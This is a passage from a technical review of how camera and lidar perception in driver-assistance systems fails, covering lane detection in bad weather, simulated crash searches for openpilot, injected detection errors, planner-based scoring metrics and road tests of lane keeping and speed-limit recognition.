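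The tests also included a few recordings of real approaches, with a person standing partly in front of the sign and a human at the wheel. At 25 mph, the five detectors' average confidence stayed near zero until the car was 19 m away, its stopping distance, and passed the required 0.75 only at about 13 m. At 10 mph, the detectors recognised the sign early, but about 10 m away their average confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 before recovering. In the faster run, all five detectors reported no sign, so a car that treated disagreement between detectors as a warning would not have been alerted.

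### Lane lines in bad light and bad weather

Lane lines are thin and often partly missing, and detecting them seems more fragile than detecting objects even when the image is good. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, simulated hardware faults inside a network that detects both objects and lanes, and lane detection degraded most.

CULane's test set has 34,680 pictures of city driving. According to *SAMIRO* (2025), it divides them into nine conditions, including night, shadow, dazzling light, crowded roads and "no line". One of the best recent detectors, *DiffusionLane* (2025), has an F1 of about 81% overall, 75% in dazzling light and 77% at night. On a different test, *PoseDriver* (2026) scores 63.6% overall, 61.0% at night and 58.3% in extreme weather. The two sets of figures are not comparable because the pictures and matching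 rules differ, but within each test, scores in bad conditions are about three to seven points lower than the overall score. The overall score already includes the bad conditions, so the gap between them and an ordinary clear day is probably larger.

Those detectors had training pictures of the conditions they would face. When they don't, the loss is much greater. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HG-Lane*, used image-generating software to turn ordinary CULane pictures into snow, rain, fog, night and dusk, with the lane lines in the same places. They then trained CLRNet, a widely used lane detector, in three ways. The figures are F1 scores in per cent, at 50% overlap:

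| Training pictures | Normal | Snow | Rain | Fog | Night | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 normal | 83.0 | 46.1 | 70.3 | 58.5 | 70.1 | 80.0 |
| 24,000 normal | 87.3 | 51.8 | 71.5 | 58.3 | 62.7 | 75.6 |
| 24,000 across all six conditions | 91.6 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 85.4 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Training CLRNet on six times as many normal images barely improved its scores in rain and fog, and its score at night fell by seven points. Adding images of the bad conditions raised every score. But the same software generated the bad-weather images for both training and testing, so CLRNet may partly have learned that software's style. Real snow also hides lane markings, so generated images that keep every line in place are an easier test.

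Darkness degrades lane detection from camera images more than from lidar. In *Cyclops* (2026), a camera-based lane detector correctly placed 96.5% of the points along lane lines in bright light, but only 71.2% in near darkness. The same network stayed at 93% or above in all lighting conditions when it used the strength of lidar reflections from the road instead, because lane paint reflects laser light strongly day or night.

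Other conditions put something on the road that looks like a line. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, built 94 scenes in a driving simulator and added shadows, reflections, road damage, or traffic that covers the lines. A fence can throw a long straight shadow, and sunlight through a railing can leave a bright stripe much like paint. They trained seven lane detectors on clean simulated pictures and compared each scene with and without the disturbance. Averaged over the seven, the losses in percentage points were:

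| Disturbance | Accuracy lost | F1 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage (cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails) | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic covering the lines | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Accuracy here is the share of points that pass the 20-pixel test described earlier. For F1, a line counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are right, so a few wrong points can make the whole line count as missed. Zhang and colleagues call shadows the most disruptive hazard. Shadows do lower accuracy the most, but reflections lower F1 slightly more than shadows do.

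The detectors lost 6.9 points of F1 at the mildest of five severity levels and 33.9 at the worst. The detector GANet lost the most, 14.6 points on average, despite scoring 83% on clean pictures. In a small test with 100 pictures for each pair of disturbances, two disturbances in the same scene were only a little worse than one.

It is hard to judge how well the simulated scenes represent real roads. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as small because detectors trained on their scenes lost only 5 to 7 points of F1 on real pictures. But a detector trained on real motorway pictures scored 97% on its own test set and 48% on the simulated one. That drop could come from either the disturbances or the artificial scenery in the simulated set.

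Worn paint is the most common complaint about lane systems, but the evidence that it degrades detection is the weakest. According to *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026), lane detectors locate lines well but do not measure how worn they are. The road damage that Zhang and colleagues studied consists of extra marks on the road, not faded lines. On real roads, the separate camera system that Yang and colleagues used had low confidence in 13% of the seconds on faded markings, 24% on covered markings and 8% on clear ones. After they adjusted for the other driving conditions, the difference between faded and clear markings could have been due to chance.

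Video helps detect lane lines that are hidden from view. SIGMA-Lane keeps information from earlier frames, and when a lorry hides a line, it avoids overwriting that information with the lorry's image. Its evaluation also counts how often a detected line flickers or stays missing. These counts are more relevant to steering than single-image scores because long gaps in detection are the dangerous ones.

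### Would the car have driven differently?

These scores don't measure whether an error would make driving unsafe. When flare cut one detector's average precision (AP) from 89% to 57%, the missed cars could have been parked across the street or stopped directly ahead, and AP gives both the same weight. Most of the tests also use separate images, so they don't show whether the detector would have found the same car a tenth of a second later. They also don't measure errors per mile, because the people who assembled the images chose how many would show night, glare or fog.

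The scores can mislead. A large drop may be harmless if the detected boxes have only shifted by a hand's width, and Sato and Chen found that a better score for a lane detector can go with worse steering. To find out which errors matter, researchers have to use the faulty output to steer a vehicle. Ceccarelli and Secci did this in a simulated town for 17 of their 130 settings.

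## Simulated driving: which detection errors end in a collision

In a driving simulator, the detector's output can control the car. The simulator renders the camera's view, the detector looks for objects in it, the planner and controller act on the detections, and the simulator moves the car and renders the next view. A missed car can therefore affect the rest of the run, including whether it ends in a collision. Several of the studies below use CARLA, an open-source simulator of streets and motorways. Because simulated crashes hurt nobody, researchers can search for rare failures and cause errors on purpose.

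### The search for openpilot's rare crashes

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, ran Comma AI's openpilot in the CARLA simulator. By then, openpilot was in more than 4,500 vehicles and had covered over 10 million miles, but nobody had published rigorous figures on its safety. Because openpilot was built for a real camera and a real clock, the researchers fed it simulated images and tied its clock to the simulator's. They also made its control software run in a fixed order to make runs easier to repeat.

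Each simulation lasted at most ten seconds, on a kilometre of motorway with a bend and five other vehicles. Norden and colleagues randomized the starting positions and speeds, the height of the sun, the cloud and rain, and the behaviour of the other drivers, which came from a neural network trained to imitate real motorway traffic. They scored each run by its shortest time to collision and counted anything below 0.1 seconds as a failure, which includes crashes and very near misses.

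Random runs are a slow way to measure a rare failure. If one run in 10,000 fails, it takes about a million runs to collect 100 failures, and 100 failures are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. At ten seconds each, that is nearly four months of simulated driving. Norden and colleagues used a method called adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches the failures in stages:

1. Run a few hundred random simulations and rank them by how close the car came to a collision.
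2. Discard the safest ones and note what fraction remains.
3. Replace them with copies of the more dangerous runs, and change each copy slightly at random. Keep a change only if the run stays at least as dangerous as the current cut-off, and favour conditions that are likely in the original random draw.
4. Repeat until the cut-off reaches 0.1 seconds, then multiply the fractions together.

If every round kept the most dangerous tenth, four rounds would reach failures with a probability of one in 10,000, and no single round would have to measure anything rarer than one in ten.

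For failures this rare, the estimate had up to ten times less variance than one from the same number of random runs. For near misses more common than about one in 1,000, random runs did better. The researchers then trained a second model on the failures they had found. Drawing new simulations from this model produced about 1,000 times as many failures as random sampling and cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision about a hundredfold.

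Openpilot failed in roughly one run in 10,000. A ten-second run at about 20 metres per second covers 200 m, so this is about one failure per 2,000 km (1,250 miles). The failures fell into four groups, according to whether there was sun or rain and whether the difference in speed between the vehicles was small or large. Small differences led to glancing collisions and large ones to violent impacts. In one run, direct sunlight blinded the camera and openpilot drove into the back of a blue car. In another, it misjudged the lane boundaries in heavy rain. According to the model of failures, those involving rain were typically twice as likely as those involving sun.

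In one of the sun-glare crashes, openpilot's internal data showed faults in both perception and planning. Before the glare, perception located the car ahead accurately and with little uncertainty. Once the sun hit the camera, the estimated position jumped well forward, and the uncertainty correctly rose to a high level. The planner computed a safe path behind the estimated position, made too little allowance for the uncertainty, and accelerated into the real car. A planner that used the nearest plausible position would probably have held back.

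Perception and planning could each have passed a separate test, because the perception system had flagged its estimate as uncertain and the path was safe for the position the planner received. Norden and colleagues therefore recommend both better vision in bad weather and more cautious planning when uncertainty is high.

The failure rate does not apply directly to cars on the road. Most cars with openpilot also have radar, which CARLA could not simulate at the time, and radar might have prevented some of the crashes. The simulation also left out the human driver and the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

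*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) later compared software-only simulation of openpilot with tests of a physical car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. With the real car, openpilot generally kept to its lane as well as a human driver or better, but when it had to stop, it let the time to collision fall much lower than a human driver did. Many of these tests ended in a collision or close to one, while the software-only runs revealed very little about safety. The simulated vehicle also responded more sharply to the controls than the real one, and a simulated car that brakes better than a real one can hide the effect of a late detection.

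### Injecting errors on purpose

Norden and colleagues waited for errors to arise, while other researchers inserted errors into the list of objects that the planner receives, as in the Apollo simulations described earlier. This let them study an error's effects without reproducing its cause.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the control software looks for a gap between them. Without injected errors, a little over 1% of 8,695 runs ended in a collision. The researchers compared these with 9,661 runs in which they injected one of six errors. At collision rates this low, the odds ratio for an error is roughly how many times as often the car crashed with the error as without it.

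| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| One approaching car missing | 5.2 |
| Blind region 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 |
| Everything rotated by 5° to 25°, as if the camera were misaligned | 2.5 |
| Ghost car | 2.2 |
| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 |
| Wrong distance to the crossing, by up to 100% | 1.5 (could be chance) |

The averages hide large differences. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no measurable effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. A 25° rotation to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Hiding or inventing the first car in the stream multiplied the odds by six, and doing the same with the third car cut them by three quarters, probably because of how this traffic was timed.

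The study also tested whether errors are worse when they bunch together. In some runs, the software chose at random whether to inject the error in every control cycle, about 70 times a second. In others it chose once, at the start, so the error either lasted the whole run or never appeared. Both used the same probabilities, with an error present about 18% of the time on average. Scattered errors raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 2.3, and lasting ones by a factor of 3.9. This fits the earlier comparison of scattered misses with misses caused by glare.

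Only about 18% of the runs in the "lasting" group contained an error. If the other runs crashed at the normal rate, roughly one in five of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

Another result is doubtful for the same reason. Nascimento and colleagues report that injected errors brought the car closer to other vehicles, with the average minimum distance falling by 1.73 m, from 8.62 m, in the lasting group. If the errors alone caused this, the 18% of runs that had one would have lost about 9.5 m on average, which is more than the original 8.62 m. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must have contributed. The collision counts look more reliable. They were no higher than normal when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%, and they rose steadily at higher probabilities.

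A small position error can matter when it determines whether an object appears to be in the vehicle's path. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated a stopped car that stuck out slightly into the lane and shifted its reported position by up to half a metre. The automated car braked late in four of ten cases, with the time to collision falling from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with a time to collision of 0.1 seconds. A simulated attacker chose the errors to do harm, so the test shows what errors of this size can do, but not how often they happen.

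*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* also covers stop-and-go traffic, where missing a car led to a collision less often than in the highway runs described earlier. But the automated car came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of the runs, compared with 2.3% when detection worked normally.

How realistic injected errors are depends on how the researcher designs them. To make them more realistic, a researcher can train a small, fast model to imitate a particular detector's mistakes. With such a model, *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) reproduced collisions in which a lidar detector had missed a vehicle or a pedestrian, and a needless stop for a ghost object with one corner in the lane. None of these would have occurred in a simulation that gave the planner the true positions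 of objects.

### Scores that follow the error to the planned path

Closed-loop tests are slow. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed three days to drive one detector through their simulated routes, compared with four minutes to score it on recorded data. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that need only recordings but still weight errors by their effect on driving.

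For lane detection, Sato and Chen measure the car's largest deviation from the lane centre within one second of simulated steering. They shift and warp recorded camera images to match the car's new position at each step. In their faster version, which uses a single image, the car steers once according to the detected lines, then follows the true lane centre for several more frames. The score is the largest deviation divided by the number of frames. The two versions agreed well on roads the researchers altered to mislead the detectors (correlations of 0.93 to 0.97) and less well on ordinary roads (0.38 to 0.93).

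For objects, the best-known score is the planning KL-divergence (PKL), from Philion, Kar and Fidler's *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They trained a neural network on recorded human driving to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. The network outputs a probability for each small square of road at each moment. It is run once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. PKL measures how much the two predictions differ by adding up P × ln(P/Q) over all squares and moments, where P is the probability with the true objects and Q the probability with the detected ones.

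Suppose the network has only two options, driving on and stopping, and given the true objects it assigns them chances of 90% and 10%. A ghost car in the lane changes these to 20% and 80%. The score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. A ghost car in a side street might change the chances only to 88% and 12%, for a score of 0.002. Average precision would count the two ghosts equally.

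When Philion and colleagues deleted cars from the detections, PKL rose more for near and fast-moving ones, while an established detection score barely changed. Ghost objects raised PKL most when they were on the car's likely path. In one leading detector's worst scene, a ghost directly in front of the car made the lorry ahead appear to be reversing. In a survey asking which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, 79% of the 730 responses matched the PKL ranking. The survey used scenes where the two scores disagreed, and some comments suggest that respondents misunderstood the task.

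PKL measures how much an error changes the car's plan, not how dangerous the change is. The score rises if an error makes the car pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, even if both sides are safe. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) makes a similar criticism and proposes measuring how much worse the new plan is by the planner's own standards.

PKL also depends on how hard the scene is to drive. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to every entry in a public detection contest. For the three detectors they examined closely, average precision fell at night but PKL improved. A likely reason is that night scenes have fewer people and cars to plan around.

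A newer approach calculates the braking that each error would require, without using a trained planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)) for a ghost object, where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. A car approaching a stationary ghost 25 m away at 8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, would have to brake at about 1.4 metres per second squared. The score multiplies the average braking by how long the ghost lasts, so a persistent ghost that requires gentle braking can score higher than a brief one that requires hard braking. For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking the car would have needed while the object went undetected.

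By these scores, 65% to 93% of errors were too minor to count as critical. The scores also overstate the danger of the rest. In one data set, about 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical were not in the automated car's path. They counted because the calculation ignores lanes and includes any vehicle that could swerve into the way. The required braking also keeps adding up because the recorded car never reacts. One ghost car scored 200 metres per second of lost speed, or 720 km/h. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick out errors to examine more closely, but say the scores cannot replace closed-loop tests.

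### Whether a better score means better driving

The table shows pairs of models that change places when the measure changes.

| Models | Ordinary score | Measure closer to driving |
|---|---|---|
| Lane detectors on altered roads (Sato and Chen) | SCNN ahead of PolyLaneNet: accuracy 68% against 59% | PolyLaneNet ahead: 0.38 m off centre against 0.48 m |
| Lidar detectors, ghost cars (Kaul and colleagues) | AB3DMOT ahead of CenterPoint: 36,239 ghosts against 40,172 | CenterPoint ahead: about a third less needless braking |

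On ordinary roads, Sato and Chen found almost no difference in steering. SCNN had an F1 score of 84% and PolyLaneNet 50%, but the cars strayed 0.21 m and 0.20 m from the lane centre, respectively. Their correlations of −0.55 or stronger, mentioned earlier, are weak evidence that better scores go with worse steering, because a negative correlation with distance from the lane centre should mean that more accurate detection went with better steering.

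The ranking of the lidar detectors also changes with the data set. On a second data set, CenterPoint caused more than twice as much needless braking as AB3DMOT. A third detector, BEVFusion, which uses cameras as well as lidar, had far fewer ghost detections than either, but it missed more cars on the first data set.

Guo and colleagues found that PKL and average precision ranked the full set of contest entries almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation fell to 0.47 among the competitive entries. Any sensible score can separate a poor detector from a good one, but the choice of score matters when an engineer has to decide between detectors of similar quality.

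Schreier and colleagues provide the main evidence that ordinary detection scores predict driving results. They tested 16 lidar detectors on 36 simulated city routes, using the same planner throughout, and compared the detectors' scores with the results. Average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, compared with 0.77 for a score based on how far the errors shifted the planned path. The best predictor was average precision with extra weight for nearby objects, at 0.955.

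This result has limits. Eight of the 16 detectors were versions that the researchers had stopped training halfway, and ordinary scores do well when detectors vary that widely in quality. The planner-based scores they tested were simple distances between paths and did not include PKL. They also used only one planner, and the choice of planner can matter a great deal. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), one planner handled 89.7% of the test events when it received the true positions of all visible objects, while another handled 56.8%, so better detection can do little to prevent the second planner's remaining failures.

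Complete driving systems show a similar pattern. The traditional open-loop score measures how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant relation between this score and performance in simulated driving. The system UniAD had one of the smallest path errors but the second-worst score in simulated driving. A newer score is calculated by following the planned path for a few seconds and checking for collisions and other faults. Across eight systems, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance in simulated driving, though some systems close together in the ranking changed places.

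Designers can also use the planner to guide detection. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that adds imaginary objects to the scene, checks where they would change the braking decision, and runs the detector there. On 155 simulated routes, it caused unnecessary hard braking less often than any other perception system tested. It also missed fewer necessary braking manoeuvres than detectors that processed the whole image at low resolution. The test covered only braking, while software that followed a fixed route handled the steering.

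### What the simulator and the tester decide

Simulated glare and rain are approximations, so a simulation can produce crashes that would not happen on the road or miss ones that would. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists the gap between simulators and real roads among the field's open problems. Norden and colleagues point out that no search method can correct for unrealistic images or drivers.

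A failure rate also depends on the conditions the tester chooses. In the openpilot study, the sun was always above the horizon, so no driving took place at night. Vehicles started at 34 to 56 mph, which is slow for a motorway. By the study's weather formula, rain fell in about 42% of the runs. If it rains during 8% of real driving, crashes caused by rain would be about five times rarer than in the simulation, all else being equal. The figure of one failure in 1,250 miles therefore applies only to the simulation's traffic and weather.

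The ranking of errors in the crossing study has the same weakness, because all 18,356 runs used one junction. A left turn across oncoming traffic might produce a different order. Even at the same junction, a camera rotated to the left would probably have been the dangerous one if the traffic had come from the right.

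## Test drives with production cars: worn markings, weather and road signs

A test drive in a production car avoids the simulator's main weakness because the road, the weather and the car's software are all real, but testers cannot choose the weather or inspect the software. They usually film the dashboard, where a symbol lights up when the car has detected its lane lines, and compare the film with the road. Yang and colleagues' estimates suggest that these symbols often stay lit when the lines are hard to detect, so detection rates based on them are probably too high.

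### What a camera needs from a lane line

A camera can find a lane line only if the line looks different from the road around it. In daylight this depends on contrast, which researchers often calculate as (L − R)/R, where L is the brightness of the line and R that of the road. At night much of the light comes from the car's own headlamps, so the line has to reflect it back towards the car. Tiny glass beads in the marking do this, and engineers measure the effect as retroreflectivity, in millicandelas per square metre per lux. *Infrastructure Assessment for Operational Design Domain of Lane-Keeping System* (Chaudhary, 2021) gives values of up to 400 for a new white line and 10 to 40 for bare asphalt.

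A wider line covers more pixels. If a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 40-degree view, a line 15 cm wide covers five or six of them at 50 m, and a 10 cm line covers fewer than four. Continuity also matters because the software has to fill in the path between dashes.

Water weakens the reflection from road markings because the beads in them bend light less under a film of water than in air. A wet road also reflects street lights and oncoming headlamps into the camera lens. Profiled markings, made of raised dots or drops instead of a smooth layer, let the water drain away.

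The European Union Road Federation recommends lines 150 mm wide with a retroreflectivity of at least 150 in dry conditions and 35 in rain. In 2019 it also recommended a contrast of at least 3:1 and uniform markings across countries. Cameras may need less retroreflectivity than this. *Visibility of Lane Markings for Machine Vision* (Van der Kooij, 2021) cites tests at a former US air base in which a commercial camera system gave a confidence score from 0 to 3. On dry nights the score reached 2 or more with a retroreflectivity of only 34. But an airfield has few of the junctions, repairs and shadows found on ordinary roads.

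### Lane detection on Dutch roads

For a master's thesis at Delft, van der Kooij had three cars drive together along 460 km of Dutch provincial roads in November 2020. They were a Hyundai Kona with an ordinary camera, an Audi RS Q8 with a camera and an infrared sensor, and a Subaru Outback with a stereo camera. The analysis recorded every 20 m whether each car's dashboard showed the left lane line, the right one, both or neither.

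The Hyundai detected both lines at 97% of the points on dry nights, its best result, and at 87.3% on wet nights, its worst. The Audi ranged from 76% on dry days to 91.4% at sunset. Infrared did not help as expected, but each type of sensor was in only one car, so the difference between the cars could come from their software. The Hyundai's daytime figures are also incomplete because the video of its display was poor.

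The Subaru did so badly that van der Kooij left it out of the analysis. The car's manual limits lane keeping to motorways and similar roads with lanes 3 to 4.5 m wide, but most lanes on the route were 2.75 m wide.

Profiled markings raised the odds that the Audi would detect a line by day about seven- or eightfold. An eightfold rise in the odds would take a detection rate of 76% to about 96%. For the Hyundai, the odds rose by a factor of 1.8 for the left line and fell for the right. Most of the profiled lines were on one of the two routes, so other differences between the routes may explain part of the effect. The statistical model was also weak, because it predicted "detected" at almost every point and was right 86% to 91% of the time only because the cars usually detected the lines.

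Retroreflectivity made no measurable difference, but the readings were two years old. Van der Kooij discarded values below 100, assuming that road crews had since repainted those lines. A stretch of road that was supposed to be in poor condition also turned out to be in good repair, so the study included little worn paint.

The cars often stopped detecting the lane lines on bends, near junctions and beside the striped areas where lanes merge or split. On one bend, lane keeping failed on two of four passes. The Hyundai lost the lines in a tunnel at night. The Audi lost them both by day and by night on a straight road with good markings and no obstruction, and van der Kooij could not explain why.

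There was no heavy rain during those drives. In an earlier field test of a Volkswagen and a Toyota, cited by van der Kooij, detection of both lines fell from 94.7% on dark, dry roads without street lights to 61.6% on dark, wet roads with street lights. Chaudhary cites another test in which wet pavement made little difference to three cars, but all of them failed in heavy rain, and even a little snow on the lines severely affected their performance.

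Chaudhary's own study compared two cars on about 250 km of provincial roads in January 2021. The cars had scored at opposite ends of a European rating of steering assistance. The better one, which the conclusion identifies as a Tesla, failed to detect its lane only twice. The other, from a Japanese manufacturer, detected its lane only 57% of the time, although the markings on 85% of the route had a retroreflectivity above 150.

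Paint quality does not explain that result. The Japanese car rarely detected lanes less than 3 m wide, however bright their lines, and did badly where the left line was solid and the right one dashed. On 17.2 km of night driving with wider lanes and other combinations of lines, it detected 99.4% of lanes. Chaudhary suspects that the car measures the lane and switches off its steering when the lane is too narrow, because Japan's motorways have lanes wider than 3 m. If so, many of these apparent perception errors came from a deliberate limit on where the system works.

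The car did worse on lines with a retroreflectivity above 200 than on slightly duller ones, because many of the brightest lines bordered narrow lanes. It detected its lane 30% of the time below 60 km/h and always above 90 km/h, but road design may explain this difference, since faster roads also tend to be wider and straighter.

SLAIN, a European Commission project that Chaudhary describes, provides better evidence on worn paint, which was also present at the site of the Mountain View crash. The project ran its own lane-detection software on recordings of roads in Croatia, Greece, Italy and Spain, and a survey vehicle measured retroreflectivity along 500 km. The faintest class made up 4.9% of detected lines and 37.3% of missed lines, while the brightest class made up 80.6% of detected lines and 47.8% of missed lines.

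These shares imply that the odds of missing a line were about 13 times as high in the faintest class as in the brightest (37.3/4.9 divided by 47.8/80.6). Nearly half of the misses were still on the brightest lines, because most of the roads had bright lines. The software was not from a production car, so the rates do not apply directly to cars on sale.

### Finding the lane and still driving badly in it

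The Tesla in Chaudhary's test detected almost every lane but did not always drive in the middle of it. On roads without a central divider, it usually kept 10 to 20 cm to the left of the lane's centre, towards oncoming traffic. On divided roads, the offset was mostly under 10 cm. A 1.85 m wide car centred in a 2.75 m lane has 45 cm to spare on each side, so a 20 cm offset leaves only 25 cm next to oncoming traffic. The driver found it very uncomfortable to leave the automation on.

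Chaudhary's explanation is that American roads have yellow lines between opposing lanes and white lines between lanes in the same direction, while Dutch roads use white for both. A system developed for American roads might then mistake the oncoming lane for one going in its own direction. The test did not check this explanation, and doing so would require data from roads with yellow lines.

Bends were harder for both cars. Of the 90 bends on the route, the Tesla steered through 38 without help and the Japanese car through 19. Neither car managed a bend whose radius changed partway round, and the Japanese car managed none with a radius below 100 m. A lane-keeping system has to fit a curve to the short piece of line it can detect ahead, and a simple curve fits a changing bend badly.

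A car can run wide in a bend even when its vision system detects both lane lines correctly. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) used signals from inside production cars to sort lane-keeping failures into errors of perception, planning and control. It found that the systems tend to follow a fixed centring strategy and drift outwards in bends in proportion to the curvature.

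Track tests may not reveal that a car consistently drives too close to oncoming traffic. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating body, drives cars through an S-bend at 80, 100 and 120 km/h. In the version of the test Chaudhary describes, the score depends on whether the car stays in its lane, not on its position within the lane. The BMW i5 stayed in its lane at every test speed, but a car that kept 20 cm too close to oncoming traffic could also do so.

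### Longer drives and stationary obstacles

In 2020, the American motoring club AAA tested complete driver-assistance systems in cars from five manufacturers. Over 4,000 miles, the systems had a problem every eight miles, mostly with lane keeping, the Associated Press reported (Krisher, 2020). In separate runs towards a simulated broken-down car, the test cars hit it about two-thirds of the time, at an average of 25 mph.

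In a newer AAA test, a person had to intervene every nine minutes (Gitlin, 2025, *Humans intervened every 9 minutes in AAA test of driver assists*). This rate is hard to compare with the older test's rate because nine minutes is nine miles at 60 mph but three miles at 20 mph.

How well emergency braking works also depends on the type of obstacle. When the German motoring club ADAC tested automatic reverse braking, the BYD Seal stopped in time for pedestrians and cyclists crossing behind it but hit stationary obstacles (Auto-Medienportal, 2025). ADAC concluded that some systems already on sale offer good protection at low cost.

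Euro NCAP's assisted-driving ratings cover collision avoidance and how the car responds to a blocked sensor or camera. The BMW i5 braked to avoid or soften a collision in every adaptive cruise control scenario, and it warned the driver in time when its camera or radar was blocked. But manufacturers know in advance which obstacles the tests use, and software may recognise a blocked lens more easily than glare or thin fog.

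Lane keeping is harder in roadworks, because temporary lines may cross old ones that crews have only partly removed. SRF Consulting's *Steering the Future* describes Minnesota tests of production systems in such work zones.

### How often cars read speed limits correctly

All new cars sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which tells the driver the speed limit and warns when the car exceeds it. The system finds the limit by reading signs with a camera, looking it up on a map, or both. To be approved, it must show the correct limit over at least 90% of a 250-mile test distance and show a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. The UK has not made ISA compulsory, although some press reports say otherwise. The consumer organisation Which? says most cars sold there use software that also has to work in the EU.

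In 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. It scored them by distance, as EU approval does, and also by the share of changes in the speed limit that the car displayed correctly. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

| Car | Correct limit, by distance | Correct limit, at each change |
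|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two columns can both be right because some stretches with a low limit are short. Suppose a road has a 60 mph limit for ten miles, interrupted by a half-mile village where the limit drops to 30 mph to protect pedestrians. A car that misses the sign at the village entrance shows 60 mph all the way, so it is correct over 95% of the distance but at only one of the two changes in limit.

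When the Tesla displayed the wrong limit, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low. The BMW was wrong less often, but by much more. The Tesla had trouble with electronic signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph.

Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Earlier German results also varied widely. Before the rule took effect, the magazine *Auto, Motor und Sport* tested the speed warnings of 146 cars. Auto-Medienportal reported that only 18 earned any points and the rest were rated unsatisfactory, though the low scores may reflect annoying warnings as well as misread signs. When the rule took effect, ADAC said the technology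 had not been tested enough and was not mature enough.

Newer tests count both distance and speed-limit changes. A draft Euro NCAP protocol from 2024 awards points to cars that exceed 80% on each measure over about 2,000 km of public roads in several countries, by day and night. If the counting rules match Thatcham's, the Tesla and the BMW would pass on both, and the MG would fail on speed-limit changes. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, suggests a minimum of 90% for speed-limit changes, which only the BMW would reach.

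In the United States, the draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) from IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, covers how a car displays speed limits and warns the driver. The tests take place on a closed track, so testers can trigger a warning without breaking the law, but track tests cannot measure how often a car misreads ordinary signs.

### When the car sets its speed by the sign

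The effect of a misread speed-limit sign depends on how the car uses the reading. If the car only displays the limit or gives a warning, the driver still controls the speed. A speed limiter keeps the car at or below the limit it has read. A reading that is too low makes the car slow when it should not, while one that is too high only lets the driver exceed the real limit. The driver can override the limiter by pressing the accelerator hard.

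Cruise control that sets the car's speed to the limit it reads can do more harm, because it also speeds the car up. Some versions of this system, which Euro NCAP calls intelligent adaptive cruise control, change speed without asking the driver to confirm. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports Thatcham's warning that an implausible limit can cause harsh braking or acceleration in such systems. Even at a comfortable braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, a car that reads 15 mph on a motorway would slow from 70 mph for about eight seconds while the traffic behind it kept its speed.

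Reading a speed limit as too high is less startling than reading it as too low, but it can be worse. A car might read 40 in a 30 mph zone and speed up. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 35 m to stop from 30 mph. At 40 mph, the same car would hit a pedestrian 35 m away at about 33 mph. One driver told Which? that her car had shown a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone.

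Misreading signs can lead to a poor rating for assisted driving. Euro NCAP graded the BYD Atto 3 "Not Recommended" in 2024, and Business Motoring's *Too low a BYD in ADAS safety tests* reports that its speed assistance did not interpret road signs correctly. Drivers may also switch the feature off, which removes the correct warnings along with the false ones. Al-Ani says many already do this, and CROW, a Dutch centre for road expertise, cites wrong signs and wrong data as reasons they might.

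### Repaint the roads or improve the cars

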